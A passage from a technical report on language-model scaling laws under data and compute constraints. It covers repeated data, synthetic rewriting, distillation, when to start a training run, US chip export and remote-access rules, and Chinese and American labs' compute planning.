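| Effective tokens | 3.7 U | 14.9 U |
| Value of a token in the last pass, relative to a fresh one | 85% | 8% |
| Extra data penalty compared with all-fresh text | 3% | 44% |

Going from 4 passes to 40 takes ten times the compute and gives four times the effective data.

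Training on the same data for up to four passes became a common rule of thumb because Muennighoff and colleagues found that the repetition increased loss negligibly. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. But under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, closing that gap would take about 20% more compute, so the compute budget should account for it.

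### When repetition raises the loss

The figures for 40 passes are too optimistic. The 2023 formula predicts that every extra pass lowers the loss a little, but real models can overfit, fitting their training text so closely that they get worse at predicting new text. The 2023 experiments included runs of 44 passes in which the loss rose partway through, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss.

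Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fully useful but add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P is a single fitted constant, about 0.023 in their main experiments. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. On runs with repeated text, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

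For a model with 1 billion parameters and 4 billion unique tokens, the formula adds a penalty of 0.017 nats after 4 passes over the data and 0.22 nats after 40. With the formula's other constants included, the predicted loss is about 0.07 nats higher after 40 passes than after 4, despite ten times the compute. Only the direction of this difference is reliable, because the runs behind the formula stopped at 16 passes and a more detailed version of it gives a far larger penalty at 40.

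They also tested the settings that each formula predicts to be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, these were 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. The model trained with their settings had a loss about 0.09 nats lower. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the 2023 formula's worse prediction to constants that the 2023 study took from Chinchilla's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-pass runs. Re-fitting them raised this to 99%, and the old formula then also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

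Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted formula for the value of fresh text. For every model size they also trained single-pass runs on different amounts of text, then read off how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after a number of passes given by

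critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At a given ratio, the number hardly depended on model size. But when the amount of text is fixed, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter. In a separate series with 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Yan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that no single number of passes is safe for every data set. They base this on a mathematical analysis of linear regression and some tests on language models.

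The way text is repeated also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model the same portion many times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, could raise the loss by 0.46 bits per byte. (Bits per byte is the loss per byte of text, which can be compared between models with different tokenizers.) According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, the worst pattern is to repeat a moderately sized part of the text many times. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps keep the forecast valid.

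For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the penalty for repeating text depends on whether active or total parameters determine overfitting, and none of these studies shows which. Suppose the developer needs 82 trillion tokens and has 35 trillion unique ones, so it makes 2.3 passes over them. With about 200 billion active parameters, the simple formula from Lovelace's group gives a penalty of about 0.0002 nats, equivalent to roughly 1% of the compute. But a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. If overfitting depends on the total, offsetting the penalty would take over a quarter more compute. The experiments used dense models, nearly all with under 3 billion parameters, so a developer planning a large mixture-of-experts run has to include repeated text in its own pilots.

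### Getting more from the same text

Kim's group at Stanford asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the text for each size.

The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update to discourage overfitting. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, and the researchers extended the curve to an infinitely large model to estimate the lowest loss the method could reach.

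The second was ensembling, which meant training several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaging their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss, nats | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
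| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last row is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. The advantage persisted at up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is thousands of times less than a frontier run uses.

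A developer short of chips can do little of this, because the five-model ensemble took thousands of times the compute of a well-proportioned single pass over the same text. The exception is weight decay, which can be changed without adding compute to a run. Lovelace and colleagues found that a value ten times the usual one cut their overfitting constant by about 70%. It also raised the loss of single-pass runs, so it helps only when the developer repeats its text enough.

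Changing the architecture may also save compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that sends each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Trained for ten passes over 100 million tokens, the model needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a carefully tuned standard model.

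### Text written by models

Developers also have models rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a scaling law in which the irreducible loss depends on f, the share of training tokens that are rewrites. They also charged for the rewriting:

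C = 6ND + 4N_r × f × D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and half the text is rewritten, the run takes a third more compute.

In one set of experiments, natural text was plentiful and the rewriter was SmolLM2, a released model with 1.7 billion parameters. The share of rewrites in the training data that worked best for predicting general text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to a forecast 32% at 10^22. The researchers then trained a 22-billion-parameter model at 10^22 FLOP, 33 times the compute of the largest pilots. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, within 1.1% of the forecast, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. They cite an earlier scaling law that had projected that paraphrased text would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

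The other experiments are closer to the position of a developer that has run out of text. They started from only 5 billion tokens, and each model's rewriter was a model of the same size trained on those tokens. Mixtures with rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriters had little outside knowledge, although Roberts and colleagues did teach them their task with 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. So rewriting can extract more from a text collection, but nobody has shown how much more at 10 trillion tokens.

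### Whether different text changes the slope

A planner who changes the source of the training text needs to know which of the scaling law's constants to re-fit. As with new training methods, small pilot runs can measure the saving from better text only if the exponent stays the same.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) varied the complexity of the text used to train two-layer transformers. They started with sequences from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, then used text from slightly better generators, and finally real web text. The last column is calculated from the other two as αβ/(α+β).

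| Training text | Parameter exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.25 |

The training text can clearly change the slope, but nearly all the change comes between text from the bigram model and text from the one-layer transformer, and developers wouldn't train on anything like either. Changing the training method affected the slope more than the last steps towards real text did. With a different rule for scaling learning rates and initial parameters, and a few smaller changes, the parameter exponent on real text was about 0.35.

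Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a reason why the data exponent should depend on the text. A model can learn how a token relates to one n places earlier only if the correlation between them stands out from chance in the training data. If correlations weaken with distance as n^(−b), and chance variation shrinks as D^(−1/2), the useful distance grows as D^(1/(2b)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls with that distance as n^(−g), then

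reducible loss ∝ D^(−g/(2b))

Both g and b are properties of the text. The researchers measured g as 0.325 on simple children's stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents agreed well with those of models they trained. The theory covers runs limited only by data. It also cannot fully explain scaling laws, because Barkeshli and colleagues found them even in random sequences whose correlations follow no power law.

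Planners more often have to choose between two collections of web text, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. Lovelace and colleagues used the same recipe on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. Their constants imply a compute exponent of 0.176 for FineWeb and 0.203 for FineWeb-Edu. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take about 51 times as much compute on FineWeb and 31 times as much on FineWeb-Edu.

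The measured slope also depends on the test text. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025), the loss of the same Qwen models fell with size at a slope of 0.103 on Australian legal text but 0.068 on C4 web text. This may also explain some of the difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, since the fitted floors suggest that Lovelace's group tested each recipe on its own kind of text.

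It is well established that better text changes the level of the curve. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, deliberately corrupted training data and found that the loss followed a formula in which poor data count as less good data. The general shape of the curve also stays the same when the text changes. Krajewski and colleagues found that their formula for benchmark scores still fitted well on C4 once they had re-fitted its constants. Switching between ordinary web collections may change the slope, but this is unproven, since the difference in slope of about 0.03 between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu comes from a single study. Over an extrapolation ratio of 100, a difference of that size would change the forecast reducible loss by about 11%. A planner who switches to a new collection should therefore re-fit the whole curve, using the same test text throughout.

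### Distillation and the bias it introduces

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on outputs from a stronger one, the teacher. The simplest method needs only ordinary access to the teacher. The developer sends it many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains on the rest. If the developer can also see the probability the teacher gave to each possible token, every example carries more information. Kim's group used distillation to reduce the compute needed to run their ensembles. They had eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

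A developer with little compute benefits because someone else has already trained the teacher. SmolLM2, the rewriter in the first set of experiments by Roberts's group, took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and had learned from specialised collections of mathematics and code. At 10^22 FLOP, a student trained only on its rewrites had a loss of 0.80 bits per byte on mathematics, compared with 1.33 for a model trained on natural web text. On code, the figures were 0.53 and 1.04. A second student of the same size, trained on a mixture with 32% rewrites, did better than the teacher on 10 of 16 kinds of general text, so the teacher's ability does not strictly limit the student's.

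The same example shows how distillation distorts a scaling law. The budget in the formula includes the compute used to write the text but not the compute used to train the rewriter, which was 11 times as much as the student's whole run used. In a curve fitted to such runs, gains that came from the teacher's compute appear to come from the student's. Another developer who used the curve without a similar teacher would predict too low a loss.

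The slope can also be wrong in either direction. Suppose training on a teacher's outputs helps a small pilot as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and this advantage halves each time the student's own compute grows tenfold, because a better student has less to learn. Effective compute then grows only fivefold at each step, so a true exponent of 0.178 looks like 0.124, and the planner would underestimate what more chips could do. If the advantage instead doubled at each step, the exponent would look like 0.232, and the planner would overestimate the benefit of more chips. This could also happen, since the best share of rewrites rose with compute in Roberts's experiments.

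A trend by calendar date can also reflect improvements in the teacher model. If a developer switches to a stronger teacher each time one comes out, part of its progress depends on those improvements and would slow if it lost access. To separate the teacher's contribution from its own, the developer can run a second set of pilots without distilled text, as Roberts's group did, and report both curves. This is difficult because web pages now contain a lot of text written by models. The group used only pages archived before 2023 to limit the amount in its natural text.

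### How much distillation explains about Chinese models

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

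Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

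These are opinions from unnamed people, and neither side has given a figure that a forecaster could use to correct a scaling curve. The experiments with rewritten text make a large effect plausible, especially in mathematics and code. But they used a small teacher and measured loss on reference answers, so they don't show how much a frontier model gains from a stronger competitor's outputs. Distillation also cannot account for all of Chinese developers' progress, because they have pretrained large models on tens of trillions of tokens and run their own RL, and both stages improve a model without a teacher. Until a developer publishes matched runs with and without distilled text, a forecaster should treat both the level and the slope of the returns to compute in its published record as uncertain.

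## Choosing when to train when the best chips are scarce

A developer that knows roughly what a run will achieve still has to decide when to start it. If it can't buy the best chips, it has four main choices: train now on the chips it has, wait for better chips or methods, rent chips in another country, or spend its compute on experiments first and do the full run later. Starting later lets it use newer chips and better methods, but leaves less time to train if the finish date stays the same.

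### The basic timing rule

Suppose a developer must finish on a set date, T, and fixes both its recipe and its chips on the day it starts, S. As time passes, methods improve and the same money buys faster chips. Together these make the effective compute available per year of training grow at a continuous rate g. If R is the amount on offer today, the whole run supplies

E = R × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Writing L for the length of the run, T − S, and dropping the factors the developer can't change, this becomes

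E ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is zero when 1 − gL = 0, so the best length is

L = 1/g

Starting a day earlier helps a run shorter than this, because the extra training time outweighs what is lost in chips and methods, but it hurts a longer run.

The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If methods improve sixfold and chips give 30% more compute per dollar each year, g is 1.79 + 0.26 = 2.05, and the best run lasts 0.49 years, or 5.8 months. If export controls limit the developer to today's chips, only the methods improve, and the best run lasts 6.7 months.

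The exact length of a run matters little. A run twice the ideal length ends with 26% less effective compute than the ideal run, which raises the reducible loss by 5.6% at the exponent of 0.178 used earlier. A run half the ideal length ends with 18% less, which raises the loss by 3.5%.

Under this rule, the best training time doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips should train for just as long and accept a smaller run.

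### Which rate of progress to use

The rule comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Counting only improvements in chips, they got a best training length of 3.6 years. Accounting for better methods shortened this to 1.2 years, and accounting for growing budgets shortened it to 6.5 months. They called the rate of progress in methods their biggest uncertainty, since their estimate of it came from computer vision. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation, assuming that each year methods improve threefold and chips improve by 35%, and got a best length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

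A sixfold rate is probably too high for this purpose, because part of it comes from RL and longer reasoning, which a developer can add after pretraining. g should include only gains from methods the developer has to choose before the run starts.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han's small pretraining runs on public recipes and data imply only 1.9-fold. The choice among these figures changes the answer by a factor of almost three:

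| Yearly gain from methods | Best length if chips improve 30% a year | Best length if chips stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 5.8 months | 6.7 months |
| 4 times | 7.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 3 times | 8.8 months | 10.9 months |
| 1.9 times | 13.3 months | 18.7 months |

A developer limited to old chips and small runs falls towards the bottom right of the table, where long runs make more sense than at the frontier.

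### Rivals and release dates

Developers haven't chosen run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the rule with 95 earlier runs, the longest of which took six months, in 2019. On average the developers used chips that were 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the compute they got for their money. Longer runs did not use worse chips, as would be expected if developers were weighing run length against chip quality. Members of the open research group EleutherAI explained that jumps in hardware are too hard to predict to plan around.

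A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold. So the rule is more useful for identifying when a run is too long than for predicting how long developers will train.

The calculation needs only a small change to account for rivals. Suppose a developer starts training today and chooses the length of the run, L. Its compute grows in proportion to L, while its rivals' effective compute grows by a factor of e^(rL), where r is their rate of growth. Its position relative to them at release is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which peaks when L is 1/r. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If all of that growth went into its training runs and methods improved sixfold a year, r would be ln(24), or 3.18, and the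 best length would be 3.8 months. That is closer to actual practice, since Llama 3 trained for up to 90 days and DeepSeek-V3 for about 54.

According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and will reach nine months in about 2027. Longer runs have supplied around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop lengthening, a rich developer can replace that growth by using more chips, but a developer that can't buy more will lose all of it.

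### Upgrading during a run

The timing rule assumes that the developer can't change anything once training starts. But a reader of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers can resume from a checkpoint after the learning method improves. Epoch AI thinks they can also add new chips partway through, with some engineering effort.

If new chips can be added to a training run already under way, most of the reason to wait for them disappears. Suppose the deadline is ten months away, the present chips supply one unit of compute a month, and a delivery in four months will triple that supply. Training on the present chips alone gives 10 units. Starting now and adding the new chips gives 4 + 18 = 22 units. Waiting for the delivery gives only 18 units, but allows a training recipe four months newer. If methods improve 1.9-fold a year, 18 units with the newer recipe achieve as much as 22.3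 units would with the old one, so the two plans are about equal. If methods improve sixfold a year, the equivalent is 32.7 units, and waiting is clearly better.

Some improvements can't go into a run that has already started, such as a new network design. If the improvement multiplies effective compute by m, and the finish date stays the same, restarting pays only when the share of the run already completed is less than

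1 − 1/m

A method worth 1.5 times the compute justifies restarting a run that is less than a third complete, and one worth twice the compute justifies restarting a run that is less than half complete.

The rule is different for a developer that rents its chips. It pays only for the hours it uses, so Sevilla and colleagues conclude that it should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. But a shorter run needs more chips at once. The run of 10^26 FLOP that takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days would take 145,000 for 20 days, and a cluster of that size is hard to rent and hard to keep busy.

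### The value of waiting for a licence

A developer that depends on export licences can't count on a steady supply of chips, and in 2026 it had to plan training runs without knowing what the next rule would be. On January 15, the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging each one separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), include testing of every shipment by an outside laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the amount of the product shipped to US customers. On May 31 the government confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences too, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. In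 November it restricted remote access.

Suppose a developer rents its chips and has money for one full run. It can train now, or wait three months to learn whether it will get a licence. With the licence, it would get three times the compute for the same money, which would cut the reducible loss by 17.8%. Without the licence, it would train the same model it could have trained now, but three months later. Its managers think a three-month delay is as bad as a 6% rise in reducible loss, and they put the chance of a licence at 40%.

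| Choice | Licence granted | Licence refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 11.8% better | 6% worse | 1.1% better |

Waiting is slightly better. It has what economists call option value, because the developer keeps its money until it knows which run the money can buy. Paying a non-refundable deposit on the better chips before the decision would give that up. In this example, waiting is better if the chance of a licence is above 34%.

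An error in the scaling law can reverse the choice. The calculation used an exponent of 0.178. An uncertainty of 0.01 either way hardly matters, as it only moves the break-even chance between 32% and 36%. But the earlier example of distillation showed that a teacher's help could disguise the true exponent by 0.054 in either direction:

| True exponent | Gain from three times the compute | Chance of a licence that justifies waiting |
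|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 12.7% | 47% |
| 0.178 | 17.8% | 34% |
| 0.232 | 22.5% | 27% |

With a 40% chance of a licence, the developer should train now if the exponent is 0.124 and wait if it is 0.232. If the two values are equally likely, knowing which is right would lower the reducible loss by about 0.46% on average, which is equivalent to the gain from 2.6% of the compute. If pilot runs could quickly settle the question, they should use at most that much compute for this decision alone.

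Methods also improve during the three months. If they improve 1.9-fold a year, they cut the reducible loss by 2.8%, and the break-even chance of approval falls from 34% to 18%. If they improve sixfold a year, they cut it by 7.7%, and waiting is better even if the developer is certain to be refused. By the same calculation, the developer should wait again three months later, and so would never train. A planner who gets that result has probably overestimated the progress in methods or underestimated the harm from delay.

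The example also depends on the developer renting its chips. If it owns them, they cost almost as much idle as in use, so it can start now and, if the licence arrives, abandon the run and start again on the better chips.

### Renting abroad after November 19

For years a Chinese developer could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to import. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

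Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all data centres that work together as one.
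- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That period ends on February 17, 2027.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for customers that have US headquarters.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, or about 15,800 for an H100. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would supply 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, around 70% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A pilot of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 run, would take 39 days on the same chips.

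As written, the rule blocks a frontier-scale training run abroad but allows large experiments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and the threshold may change.

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told rental companies they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia itself had refused only customers that rented out more than half their chips to Chinese firms. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since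 the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. But a developer would take a large risk by planning a year-long run around this exemption, because the US government could close it as it closed the last one.

### Lead times, stockpiles and rental prices

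Buyers have to order chips well before they need them. The rental company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a developer has nine months until its deadline, a three-month installation takes up a third of its training time. Ordering three months earlier means buying slightly older chips, which reduces compute by only about 6%. Ordering early is usually better, even if the pilot runs aren't finished. The developer can order general-purpose chips and decide the model's size later.

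Stockpiling means buying chips early in case the developer loses access later. Suppose a developer can buy now or in a year. If it still has access in a year, its money will buy 30% more compute than today. If it has lost access, it will have to buy domestic chips, and its money will buy, say, half as much compute as today. If the stockpiled chips would sit unused all year, buying now gives more expected compute only when the chance of losing access exceeds 37.5%. If the developer can use them immediately, it also gains a year of computing, so a much smaller risk justifies buying now.

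Chinese companies evidently hold large stocks of chips, some acquired illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They infer this partly from trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers and goods that passed through other countries account for part of that gap, so the estimate also relies on the firm's private data.

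Rising rental prices can make waiting expensive. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% so far in 2026. At that pace, the price would roughly double in a year, cancelling out a 1.9-fold yearly gain from better methods. A long contract protects a renter from such increases but commits them to chips that will age.

The November rule then cut off Chinese customers, which made the newest chips slightly cheaper for their competitors. The rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Stan reports that owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale and that Asian data centres are looking for American customers.

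### Dividing compute between experiments and the final run

A developer that delays its full run can use the time for experiments that improve the recipe. Suppose it spends a share s of its compute on them, and the resulting gain in efficiency grows as s^r. The effective compute of the final run is then proportional to

(1 − s) × s^r

which is largest when s = r/(1 + r). The developer can estimate r from its own history. If doubling the compute spent on experiments raises the efficiency gain by 19%, r is 0.25 and a fifth of the compute should go to experiments. If it raises the gain by 41%, r is 0.5 and the best share is a third. Spending half on research, as in the earlier example of a 10^26 run, is right only if doubling the experiments doubles the gain.

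Some methods show a benefit only in large runs, so a developer whose experimental budget is below a certain size can't discover them. This formula misses that limit because it assumes experiments can be divided up freely. But a developer that can copy published methods gets part of the gain without experiments, which lowers r and leaves more for the final run.

The November rule may also lead developers to do their experiments and the full training run in different countries. If suppliers become less strict, a developer could continue experiments abroad, below the threshold, and do the full run in China. It would then have to repeat a few pilot runs on Chinese chips before relying on a curve fitted to runs on Nvidia chips.

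### What Chinese developers are doing

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, so its next major model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027.

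If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, a doubled interval implies that Moonshot gets about half of its supply from abroad. But the company could keep the six-month interval and train with half the compute, which would raise the reducible loss by about 13%. Under the timing rule, the choice depends on how fast methods improve. A run that starts six months earlier has twice as long to train but uses methods that are six months older. If methods improve sixfold a year, the older methods reduce effective compute by a factor of 2.45, and the longer run ends with 18% less than the later one. If they improve 1.9-fold a year, the factor is 1.38, and the longer run ends with 45% more.

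Moonshot's expectation therefore makes sense if its pretraining methods improve at roughly the slower rate, or if it believes a weaker model would not be worth releasing. The interval also includes experiments, RL and testing, so it does not directly measure how long the company trains.

Z.AI, another Beijing developer, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but it has been delayed. According to a person quoted by The Business Times, the model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the new chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Upgrading an existing model takes far less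 compute than training the larger one, and it gives customers something new while the large run waits.

MiniMax chose to release early and improve later. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that on December 6 the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave its new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. He promised a stronger version soon, which gave him a reason to mark the current one down. Yan also said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, after the team redesigned the system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. A planner can't use the 55-fold figure as a rate of progress in training, because it doesn't separate training from running the finished model.

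The evidence about DeepSeek's timing is weaker. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies whose flagship models are stalling and attributes this to US restrictions. The reported plan to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips may also be a cause, since moving to a new kind of chip takes months of software work.

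DeepSeek has meanwhile moved some of the work of serving customers to Ascend chips, which frees Nvidia chips for training. On December 1 it released the software it uses for this. Chi and Xu report that one Ascend card brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. If there are enough customers to keep the cards busy, using 1,000 of them for a 100-day training run would cost DeepSeek about $42 million in lost revenue.

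Waiting for domestic supply is a more realistic plan than it was a year ago. Chi and Xu report that China's total AI computing power grew 146% in the year to September 2026, to about 2.5 times its earlier level. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew to 2.6 times its earlier level in a year. The two sources may count different things, but if the rates are as close as they look, Chinese developers as a group are keeping pace but not catching up.

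### Buying ahead at OpenAI and Anthropic

Bad timing does less damage to the richest American laboratories because they can finish a large run sooner. Colossus 1, a data centre that Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could in principle supply 10^26 FLOP in ten days. Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips, at the 800 TFLOP/s each assumed earlier, are equal to about 40,000 H100s. A badly timed run sets Anthropic back a few weeks, while Meituan could lose most of a year's plan to a similar mistake.

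The main decision for these laboratories is how much to buy years ahead. Epoch AI gives these figures:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier | 1.4 gigawatts, by OpenAI's internal estimate |
| Equivalent in H100s | About 1.7 million | Probably over 1 million |
| Spending on compute | About $16 billion in 2025 and a planned $50 billion in 2026 | About $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, reportedly doubling in the second |
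| Further plans | "Low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 | Multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and up to $15 billion a year for xAI's data centres |

Epoch calls its estimates of the laboratories' compute more tentative than its usual data.

A laboratory that buys too much pays for idle chips, and one that buys too little turns away customers or delays research. Inventory planners balance the two by ordering enough to cover demand with probability

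cost of shortage/(cost of shortage + cost of excess)

Suppose an idle chip costs $4 an hour under a long contract, and a missing one costs $12 an hour in lost profit. The laboratory should then order enough chips to have a 75% chance of meeting its demand. If it expects to need anywhere from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, with every number equally likely, it should order 85,000, well above the average of 70,000. If a better forecast narrowed the range to between 60,000 and 80,000, it should order 75,000. The 10,000 chips saved would have cost about $350 million a year.

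This helps explain why laboratories with fast-growing revenue buy more chips than they expect to need. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes a shortage very costly. But the balance can change quickly if demand disappoints, because the profit lost from a missing chip falls towards zero while the laboratory still has to pay for the chips it contracted. It also can't easily pass on its surplus if other buyers have overestimated demand too.

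Epoch AI doubts that buying can continue at this rate for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total supply. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, continuing to increase their own fourfold a year would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If the leading laboratories' compute grew only twofold a year and methods still improved sixfold, the best run length for a developer trying to keep up with them would rise from 3.8 months to 4.8.

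## Judging whether another developer's returns will carry over

When OpenAI or Anthropic gets a better model from a larger run, smaller developers have to decide whether the same increase in compute would improve their own models as much. The improvement also depends on the training recipe, text and chips used, so a developer with different text and chips may gain less.

A developer should compare its returns with a rival's by multiples of compute rather than by money spent, because additional chips may provide less compute per dollar. If a rival uses ten times its previous compute and cuts its reducible loss by 34%, as the exponent of 0.178 implies, the developer should ask what ten times its own previous compute would do. If the developer triples its budget but can spend the extra money only on chips that provide half as much compute per dollar, it only doubles its compute and cuts its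 reducible loss by 12% instead of 18%.

### Level and slope

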